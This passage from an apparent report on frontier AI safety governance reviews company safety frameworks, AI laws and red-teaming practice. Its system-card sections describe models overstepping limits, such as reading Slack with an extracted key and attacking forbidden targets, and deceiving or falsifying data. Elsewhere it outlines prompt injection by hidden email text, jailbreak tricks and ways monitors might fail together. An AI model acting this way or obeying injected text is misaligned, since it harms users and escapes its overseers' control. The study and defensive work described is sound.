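- Meta's framework covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, so an agent that exceeded its authority might fall outside it altogether. Meta did say that it would stop developing a model at the critical level if it could not reduce the risk.
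- Microsoft covered advanced autonomy, and rated models from low to critical using descriptions rather than scores. This gives its staff flexibility, but it also gives them room to argue a rating down.
- xAI covered loss of control and used numerical thresholds. These are harder to argue with, but xAI described them only as measures that it "may utilize".

### Anthropic's move from a pledge to reports

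Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

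Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's own rules already took rivals' releases into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might release a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one.

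The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk before going ahead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it must match those measures before going ahead.

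"Highly capable" means that the model has reached the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency normally each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain, so doubling the speed would fit two years' gains into one, for about an 81-fold gain. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI's help.

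The objection is that these conditions may never apply. Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence about a rival's unreleased models, and it acknowledges in the policy that in many cases it won't know enough to tell. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. A company under pressure to launch could convince itself that a competitor was close behind, much as the managers at Marshall convinced themselves about the seals.

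In return, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which set out its threat models, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It must also report where its practice departed from the previous report. At least 200 employees see the full text, so executives would find it hard to mislead the public without many colleagues noticing. Anthropic must get outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for it.

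The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, cautiously supports the new policy. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep, but says that the net effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies respond. That seems right but incomplete, because a firm rule is useful to staff as well as to outsiders. A junior researcher who wants to delay a launch can point to a rule that everyone has already accepted, whereas under the new policy they have to win an argument about risks and benefits with people who outrank them.

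Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it likes. It later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. So a company may slow down without having promised to, but outsiders then have no rule for judging whether it slowed down enough.

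### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training continues

Most release rules take effect after training ends, but a model can already act during reinforcement learning, when it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, therefore proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, though OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

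A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it down until there is evidence for each part. The top claim might be that an agent in training will not cause serious harm outside its sandbox, the sealed-off computer system it works in. The supporting claims might be that the agent can't reach the internet, that a monitor would notice if it did, and that someone could stop it in time. The evidence could include attempts to break out, tests of the monitor on planted misbehaviour, and timed shutdown drills. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries and stress that such a case argues for safety in a particular context. A case for a sandboxed agent therefore does little to show that the same agent would be safe with access to staff email.

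Such an argument is easy to overstate. If the sandbox fails once in 100 attempts and the monitor misses one escape in ten, both will fail together once in 1,000 attempts only when the failures are independent. An agent clever enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be better than average at hiding from the monitor. Reviewers should therefore ask what could defeat several safeguards at once, which is the same problem as a shared blind spot in a team.

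The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what OpenAI wants these documents to cover. Developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat at their tasks, and track whether models can tell that they are being tested. They should keep records that nobody can alter, and build an alert that reaches a person on call and automatically pauses the run. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, because a model graded on its reasoning might learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, which would make monitoring it less informative.

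The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside the company or by customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*) wasn't sure they would be enough, but thought they would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried them out. By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI still writes and judges its own safety cases, and it profits if they pass.

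OpenAI has since proposed common standards that would address part of this problem. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want every company to show that it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set level of capability, as InfoCom reported on 1 December. At the first level, companies would mainly have to show that they can monitor what their models are doing. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels.

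### What the law requires of the organisation

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's numbered tiers follow this pattern.

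Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code suggests, for example, that a board committee could oversee risk while research and product heads manage it. The executive who supports and monitors their work should not also run the core business. If one person held all these roles at the company with the wayward agent, they would be checking their own decision to give the agent access.

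Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its signs include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions about risk, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns. The IAEA panel gave nuclear plants a similar list in 1991. The anonymous surveys have the same weakness as other measures of safety climate, and a company can try to raise its score without improving its culture.

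California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower but makes a company's own promises binding. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains the largest models must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds, internal governance and use of outside assessors. It must also cover the risk that a model evades oversight while the company uses it internally, which is the danger in the password example. The developer must review the framework every year and publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

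If a company can be fined for breaking its own rules, it has a reason to make them less demanding. OpenAI puts its legal commitments in its Governance Framework, which it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and puts practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also uses separate documents for California's SB 53. California may therefore find the companies' more ambitious promises the hardest to enforce.

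California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI may be able to rebut the allegation, but it shows that a government lawyer is prepared to make culture part of a case. Evidence in such a case, such as internal messages, might reveal more about a company's culture than any published policy.

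New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to have a safety framework and report serious incidents. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers had to register from November. Illinois has added an audit requirement, which SB 53 lacks. Audits matter because a regulator who reads only the framework has only the company's own description of its work.

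A federal law could override all of these state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a national law to replace them. The order can't override state laws by itself. If Congress overrode them without imposing similar duties, American developers would go back to making promises they could withdraw.

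### Promises and practice

In an unusually candid review in October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short in its first year under the original version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests did not use basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step, so they might have underestimated what the model could do. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required.

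Anthropic judged that none of this had put people at more than minimal risk, and its remedies were partly to follow the rules better and partly to loosen them. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it found that the shorter interval led to rushed work. That reason is sensible and the delay was trivial, but Vaughan's engineers also had sensible reasons each time they accepted a little more damage. It is therefore worth comparing the latest policy with the first one as well as with the one before it.

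Companies can also act before they update their written policies. According to IT之家, OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, while it was still rewriting the framework meant to govern such decisions. Someone who had read only the 2025 document would not have expected the halt.

To judge whether a policy works, outsiders would need to see the test results, the advice executives received and what they did with it. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not the quality of the decisions. In the password example, the reviewer could confirm that the right people had received a report on the agent, but would not have to say whether it was wise to let the agent resume work.

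## Red-team exercises as companies report them

Outsiders rarely see the advice that executives receive before a launch, but several companies have published accounts of how they attack their own systems.

### One exercise from start to finish

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's AI red team, describes how a scammer could attack an assistant that summarises a user's emails. The scammer sends the user an email with hidden text that tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and display a malicious link. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. It works because language models often fail to distinguish the instructions they should follow from the text they should only process.

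Before a red-team exercise begins, someone has to choose which threats to test. Microsoft's red team starts from a harm, such as stolen client data, and works back to the ways an attacker could cause it. It also considers users who run into a failure by accident. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024) that OpenAI staff first choose what to test because they have seen the early test results, and that outside testers may then narrow or widen the scope. If the staff assume that the attacker is always the person typing, nobody will test for attacks through incoming email, and the final report won't show the gap.

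The company also picks the testers. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised expertise in areas such as natural science and cybersecurity, whereas for the image generator DALL-E 3 it put more weight on experience of misinformation and bias. The email assistant needs a tester who knows how phishing works. Ahmad and colleagues warn that testers often have research or business interests, and that seeing a model early may give them an unfair advantage. Early access could also make them reluctant to embarrass a company that might not invite them back.

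Next, the company decides what the testers can use. They might get a raw model without safeguards, a model with some safeguards, a nearly finished product, or the product that customers already have. Testing a raw model gives an early idea of the dangers, but the model can be clumsy to use, and later training may make the findings obsolete. The released product is the most realistic, but users may find its flaws before the testers do. Testers who get the email assistant's model without a mailbox attached may well miss the attack.

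The testers then write emails with hidden instructions, perhaps in white text or in another language. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) sets out the rules Google's AI Red Team follows in such attacks. The team may attack only systems that Google's parent company owns and manages, it may not bribe or threaten anyone, and it uses made-up accounts to avoid touching real customers' data. Testers keep a detailed log and later compare it with what the company's defenders noticed. Without a log, a tester who got the malicious link to appear once might be unable to show how.

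Someone must then decide whether each result counts as a failure. For example, the assistant might show the link but warn that it looks suspicious. OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers the case. If none does, they decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. Because the company writes the policy, it can settle the disagreement in its own favour and not count the result as a failure.

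OpenAI asks testers to report the prompt, the output, the type of risk, how serious it is and why they think so. A finding can become vaguer as people pass it up the company, so that "A stranger can use the assistant to steal a client's files" reaches the executives as "some prompt injection risk remains". Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to block one.

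Microsoft's red team only finds flaws, and product teams fix them. This helps keep the testers independent, but it leaves the repair to people with a launch date to meet. With an email assistant, for example, they could train the model to ignore instructions in emails or stop the assistant from displaying links from unknown senders. The second fix is more dependable. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model that reads untrusted text could output anything, including any private information it can access.

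Finally, the testers attack again. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair. If the testers resend only the original email, the assistant may pass because it has learned to recognise that email, even though a reworded version would still get through. Fixes can also create new weaknesses, so a good retest includes new attacks as well as old ones.

### From crowdworkers to permanent red teams

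Current methods grew out of exercises from before 2025, which are now mostly of historical interest. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers from the company's models. Feffer and colleagues report that crowdworkers in such exercises spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, and that Anthropic published a dataset of 38,961 attacks. Crowdworkers can recognise an insult, but few could tell whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work.

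By 2023 Anthropic was also using specialists. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from an industry body, describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. Anthropic and the experts agreed on which threats mattered most, what normally stops people from carrying them out, and which tasks would show whether a model could remove those obstacles. Anthropic taught the experts to jailbreak its models, or get around their safety training. The models sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, and Anthropic used the results to develop repeatable tests and safeguards. It now has a standing Frontier Red Team for these dangers.

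OpenAI recruited 41 outside specialists to test GPT-4. At Microsoft, more than 20 staff experts first explored the raw GPT-4 model. More than 50 then attacked Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product built on it, in weekly rounds. The second group had a list of risks from the first but still found new ones, which is early evidence that testing a model doesn't replace testing the product.

Microsoft set up its red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that crude attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers typed the request, but often complied when they wrote the same request on an image. In another operation, testers used a little-spoken language to get a system to reveal its internal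 functions. They then used hidden instructions to make it write a program that ran those functions, and extracted private user data with the program.

Some of the team's tests involve no attacker. To look for gender bias, staff asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker has worked to get it.

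Microsoft's account is convincing on how systems fail but covers repairs in much less detail. Only one of its five case studies describes how the product team fixed the flaw. In that case, a video-processing service relied on an outdated component that could give an attacker access to internal resources, so the team updated the component and isolated it from the network. Fabian and Rosenblatt describe Google's methods without reporting particular findings, so their article is useful mainly as a guide to practice.

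### What automation adds

Automated red teaming uses software, often another language model, to attack a model. In an early version at Google DeepMind, one model wrote questions, the target model answered them, and a scoring model picked out the harmful answers. The Frontier Model Forum says this produced about 500,000 questions, roughly 13 times the number of attacks in Anthropic's crowdworker dataset.

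Automation also makes it easy to repeat an attack. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a rare failure may appear only after many attempts, as with the agent and the stray password. Microsoft built PyRIT, a free tool that rewrites prompts, runs known attacks and scores the answers, partly so that testers could estimate how often a failure occurs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to train and test its models. A model trained this way might learn to resist GPT-Red and little else, so OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it had kept out of training.

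In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, a security company, used 1,810 attacks from its own competitions to estimate how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Its estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI used for comparison. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because the attacks were different. Gray Swan's measure is probably more relevant to someone whose assistant reads hundreds of emails a day, because real attackers can keep trying.

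People are still needed to notice threats that nobody has thought of. During red teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature, OpenAI discovered that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice unprompted. A program that scored only the words would have missed this. The defect could also help fraudsters, and OpenAI then built safeguards and automated tests for it.

Judging harm is also hard to automate. Microsoft uses models to grade simple cases, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but relies on specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. It has worked with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to distressed users. Ahmad and colleagues expect judging to get harder as models improve, since testers will need more knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer.

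### What system cards from 2026 report

OpenAI published the Astra card when it released the model on 3 September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people rely on. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Nothing in the simulation could reach a real network.

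When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra misbehaved in this way in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they more explicitly ruled out using it, the figure fell to 2 of 500. In some runs Astra invented identities to deceive developers, or made honest contributions first to win their trust. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Astra frequently wrote in its reasoning that the setting might be fake. When OpenAI described the result, the institute couldn't yet tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour and was still running experiments to find out.

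Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a nearly final version of Astra for three days. On two of those days, it had fast access and could read the model's chain of thought. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of the samples that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

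OpenAI also ran its own tests, in which it gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the planted target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. But the institute found that Astra did attack forbidden targets in a different setting, which is a good reason not to read too much into OpenAI's result. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to stress that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

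OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, although OpenAI has not attributed the delay to any single red-team finding. One reason was an incident in July in which other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Another was Astra's hacking ability. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

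Those tests helped convince OpenAI that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and added a monitor that can stop unauthorised actions by the model. This is fairly good evidence that testing can change the terms of a release, especially when the company has decided in advance what it will do about a given result. It is less clear how much OpenAI would have done without the Hugging Face incident.

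Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers prompt injection, automated influence campaigns and the misuse of agents that write code or operate computers. It reports that the model sometimes gave longer and more detailed answers than desirable in conversations about reducing the harm of risky behaviour. The model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, because it was given safety instructions there, than it did for developers who accessed it without such instructions. Those developers may therefore need to add their own protections.

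Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted by the blogger Willison, 2026). How impressive this is depends on how skilled the attackers were and how often they tried. For Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, Anthropic reported separately on outside red teamers and on attackers that adapt to the model's defences. It also ran a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. These attackers were more varied than those in the 2022 exercise, but that doesn't show whether their findings affected the launch.

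### Can outsiders compare the results?

Feffer and colleagues found in 2024 that the six exercises they studied differed so much in aim, method and disclosure that outsiders could not usefully compare them. Some lasted six or seven months, while participants in others got less than an hour per task. Only half of the reports included specific examples of harmful behaviour. Companies often withheld details of their fixes, so readers could not tell whether those fixes had dealt with the problems.

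All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision against releasing the model. Companies may have ignored their red teams, or they may have fixed the worst flaws before release. Feffer and colleagues also looked for exercises in public reports and news stories, where a company that quietly abandoned a model after a bad result would be unlikely to appear.

The Astra card addresses part of this criticism. OpenAI names its outside testers and often gives the number of runs. It also puts an older model through many of the same tests, so readers can compare the two. But OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare the card's safety scores with those in earlier cards, because the tests and graders change.

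Comparing companies is even harder. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's models, citing Anthropic's figure of 96% of prompt injections prevented when the model used tools and, for GPT-5, an outside assessment by Fujitsu in which about 20% of injections succeeded. The tests used different attacks and measures, so these numbers don't show which model was safer. VentureBeat also noted that Google claimed increased resistance for Gemini 3 but didn't publish absolute success rates for attacks on each part of the product.

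Figures for testing effort have similar limits. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers for the original GPT-5, an average of about 12 hours each. The total doesn't show whether the testers spent that time on new attacks or on repeating familiar ones. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common system for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which could make their reports easier to compare. To compare failure rates, companies would also need to run the same attacks, with the same number of attempts and similar safeguards switched on.

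### Testing the model and neglecting the system

Majumdar and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teams concentrate on models and neglect the systems around them. They want red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. A red team for the email assistant would first ask whether the product needs access to the whole mailbox. Later it would ask who would notice a theft and what will happen to stored emails when the company shuts the product down.

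Companies have answered the technical part of this criticism fairly well. Microsoft's team attacks whole products, and Fabian and Rosenblatt say the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act. OpenAI tested how Astra responded to a message board that urged agents to misbehave. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the harmful instructions, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52%.

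OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company to see how Astra would have behaved. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Testing Astra only as a chatbot would not have revealed this.

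The organisational part of the criticism still stands. Neither Microsoft's nor Google's account describes a red team asking whether the company should build a product. Executives could reasonably reply that deciding this is their job, and a red team reviewing every business decision may have less time to find flaws. But if no one independent questions the plan, testers may spend months securing an assistant that never needed such broad access.

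Majumdar and colleagues also want companies to track each problem until someone has confirmed that the fix works, since otherwise red teaming is only for show. Companies could publish the results without revealing how to carry out an attack. For each release, a company could state how many serious flaws its testers reported, how many it fixed and retested, and how many it knowingly accepted.

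## Field trials and interviews: threat modelling and red teaming at work

Companies say little in their reports about what happens to a flaw after a tester finds it and before the product ships. Researchers have to follow staff at work or interview them to find out. Computer security has at least one good field trial of threat modelling. Most research on AI red teams so far consists of interviews.

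### Threat modelling in computer security

Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems (*The Battle for New York*, 2018). They used centre of gravity analysis, a method from military planning. Staff begin with what they have to achieve and identify the thing it most depends on. They then work out what that thing needs to function and how an attacker could interfere with those needs, and propose a defence. For example, someone who looks after a login system might realise that everything depends on a handful of administrator accounts, and that an attacker could take one over with just a stolen password.

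After 30 days, 20 of the 25 participants were regularly using threat modelling in their daily work without reminders. By 120 days, defences that participants had designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts and stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. The city had also dealt with three vulnerabilities in public-facing servers.

This is unusually good evidence because the researchers looked at what changed in a working system, not only at whether staff liked the training. But the trial had no control group, so the city might have adopted some of these defences anyway. The 541 blocked attempts also can't be counted as 541 averted break-ins, since many attacks fail for other reasons. And because Cyber Command exists to provide security, its staff did not have to persuade a product manager to delay a launch, which is often the hard part at a company.

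A threat model can also be useful and still miss most of the threats. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) measured this in *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique*. The technique, STRIDE, takes its name from six kinds of attack:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data or code
- repudiation, or denying that one did something
- information disclosure
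- denial of service, or making a system unavailable
- elevation of privilege, or gaining more access than one should have

The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system, then asks which of these attacks could affect each part. In the study, 57 master's students in computer science applied the technique, and the researchers checked their answers.

About 81% of the threats the students listed were real (their precision), and they listed about 36% of all the real threats (their recall). At these rates, students examining a system with 100 real threats would find 36, miss 64, and list about 8 that were not real. Low recall is hard to notice because a reviewer can check each threat on the list but has to think of the missing ones unaided.

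Experienced staff would probably do better than students. But researchers can only count the missed threats they know about, so the true recall may have been even lower than measured.

Neither study concerns AI. An AI model might behave differently when it is being tested, unlike New York's servers. STRIDE is also built around attackers, so it has no obvious place for harm that involves no attacker, such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose. Threat models for AI can probably also be tidy and accurate yet badly incomplete.

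### Resistance, inertia and "mediocracy" in China

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with people who did. Some worked for technology companies, on products for shopping, fashion, schools and therapy. Others were university researchers or worked for firms hired to attack clients' systems. Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it happening just before release.

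This timing contributes to what Ren and colleagues call organisational resistance, in which a company refuses to make the changes that a serious finding requires. One team testing weather prediction software got in through a backdoor, paused the sensors that fed the AI system, and generated entertaining reports of weather disasters that had never happened. The people in charge first thought the reports might be good for social media promotion. When they understood what the attack meant, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not fix it. Another tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that they should let the blue team, the defenders, win.

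Organisational inertia means that a red team finds few problems because of how it works, even though the system may not be safe. One interviewee said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for bugs that follow from the training, where the defenders expect them to look. Another described a manager who told testers to use their imaginations and avoid any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. This was poor advice, since a reworded version of an old attack may still work.

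Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" to mean that a company deals with the worst cases and otherwise does just enough to avoid trouble. An engineer at a shopping platform said that regulators were unlikely to single her company out as long as another company was worse. She said her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant on AI safety. Compliance can also narrow what a test covers. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. Such a test could miss a model that avoids every word on the list but still gives dangerous advice.

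Hiring specialists did not always solve the problem. Psychologists advised one company on a therapy product, but they didn't know how generative AI worked, and users were often confused or dissatisfied when a machine gave them standard psychological questionnaires. The company shortened the questionnaires and arranged for a human counsellor to follow up when people testing the product showed signs of distress.

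The findings from these interviews can't be generalised to frontier developers in the United States. Participants joined the study through social networks or through each other. Their average age was 26, more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, and five were university researchers. Chinese companies also answer to different regulators, who care about different content. An American developer with a permanent red team and a published safety policy follows different rules and probably pays its testers more. It still has launch dates and sunk costs, so similar resistance would not be surprising, but Ren and colleagues' evidence doesn't show how common it is there.

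### How builders of test sets decide what counts as harm

Someone has to decide what a red team looks for, and much of that decision is built into red-team datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke harmful output. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse these datasets.

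Participants who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm. One took harmful questions from BeaverTails, which sorts them into 14 categories. Others filtered prompts with a company's moderation software, and so adopted that company's definition. They did this for practical reasons, since using the same data as earlier researchers makes results comparable. But hardly any of them checked whether the original categories were good. One who examined BeaverTails closely found that most of its harmful actions were rewordings of each other. People who reused data also had to choose which prompts to include. One concentrated on illegal suggestions because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities.

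People who built their own datasets had to choose the categories themselves. One wanted to test for stigmas, meaning prejudices against particular groups. His team asked people about stigmas and read papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to include, both to the team and to people living in the United States. This method would have excluded a stigma found only in, say, rural India.

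A third approach is to collect real conversations. One participant defined 22 categories of risk before his testing sessions began, whereas another read users' conversations with a chatbot and grouped the findings into six categories. Fixed categories make it easier to check coverage, but testers may overlook a harm that nobody listed. Categories drawn from the conversations can include unexpected harms, but they depend more on who is reading.

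Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that practitioners leave out the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular people at risk. Nineteen of the 22 participants tested only single exchanges of one prompt and one answer. A model that refuses a blunt request for bomb-making instructions may provide them over a longer conversation in which the user hides the purpose. Participants also tended to assess risk for people in general, without asking whether an answer harmless to most adults might hurt a child.

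Language and law also complicate red teaming. When one participant asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would harm his eyesight, it answered harshly and sarcastically in English but told him not to worry in Chinese. Another, who had moved abroad for his research, was unsure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the two countries' laws differed.

Counting successful attacks is also difficult. A model might respond to the bomb request with fictional instructions that would never work. If testers count every answer except a refusal, they will overstate the danger. To avoid this, they have to know which instructions would work. One participant pointed out that only a professional could judge instructions for making poison gas. None of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with anyone outside computer science. Companies have sometimes done better,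 as when Anthropic brought in biosecurity experts.

The study is mostly about universities, since fifteen participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The researchers also excluded work on images, code and security exploits, which matter a lot to developers of AI agents. Some of the gaps they found may be due to a lack of money or access rather than narrow thinking. For example, OpenAI cut off one participant's laboratory from its models because the laboratory's red-team tests had broken the terms of use. The findings apply to companies to the extent that those companies use the same public datasets or hire the people who learned the trade by building them.

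### From a finding to a fix

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, gives the most detailed account of what happens after a test. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public red-teaming events. Many of the interviews date from the second half of 2023, when companies were still working out their routines, so some of the complaints may be less true now.

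One shocking output is rarely enough to change a policy. A team first has to look for similar cases, work out whether they form a pattern, agree on a label for the problem and measure how often it occurs. One interviewee called the labelling "excruciatingly long". A team can measure only a limited number of problems at once, so studying one first delays fixing the others.

Repairs may be difficult even when everyone agrees they are necessary. Engineers can often patch a flaw in conventional software, but no equivalent patch fully fixes a flaw in a language model. Developers may do better to change the system around the model, for example by updating a filter, but this can cause new problems. Some developers added words such as "female" or "Black" to users' prompts behind the scenes to make an image generator's pictures of people more varied. Singh and colleagues say the same strategy lay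 behind the controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era.

Retraining a large model would cost millions, so a company may put off a deeper repair until the next version. One interviewee thought OpenAI should not begin training GPT-5 until it had dealt appropriately with what red teamers found in GPT-4. A practitioner who trained models said her team red teamed major releases but not minor updates, because testing every update would be too expensive and would slow down experiments.

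The same practitioner described a gap between the people who best understood how to reduce a harm and the people who controlled how a model was used. She could change a model's data and training objective, but she did not deploy it, and customers could train it further without her seeing the result. Another interviewee, who had tested a model for a company, never learned what the company changed as a result. The developers told him only that they might use his prompts to update their safety filters.

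Confidentiality agreements, which are meant to let companies share unfinished models safely, can stop a finding even earlier. Some contractors chose not to tell the company that had hired them about a safety problem because they wanted to remain free to speak or write about it publicly later.

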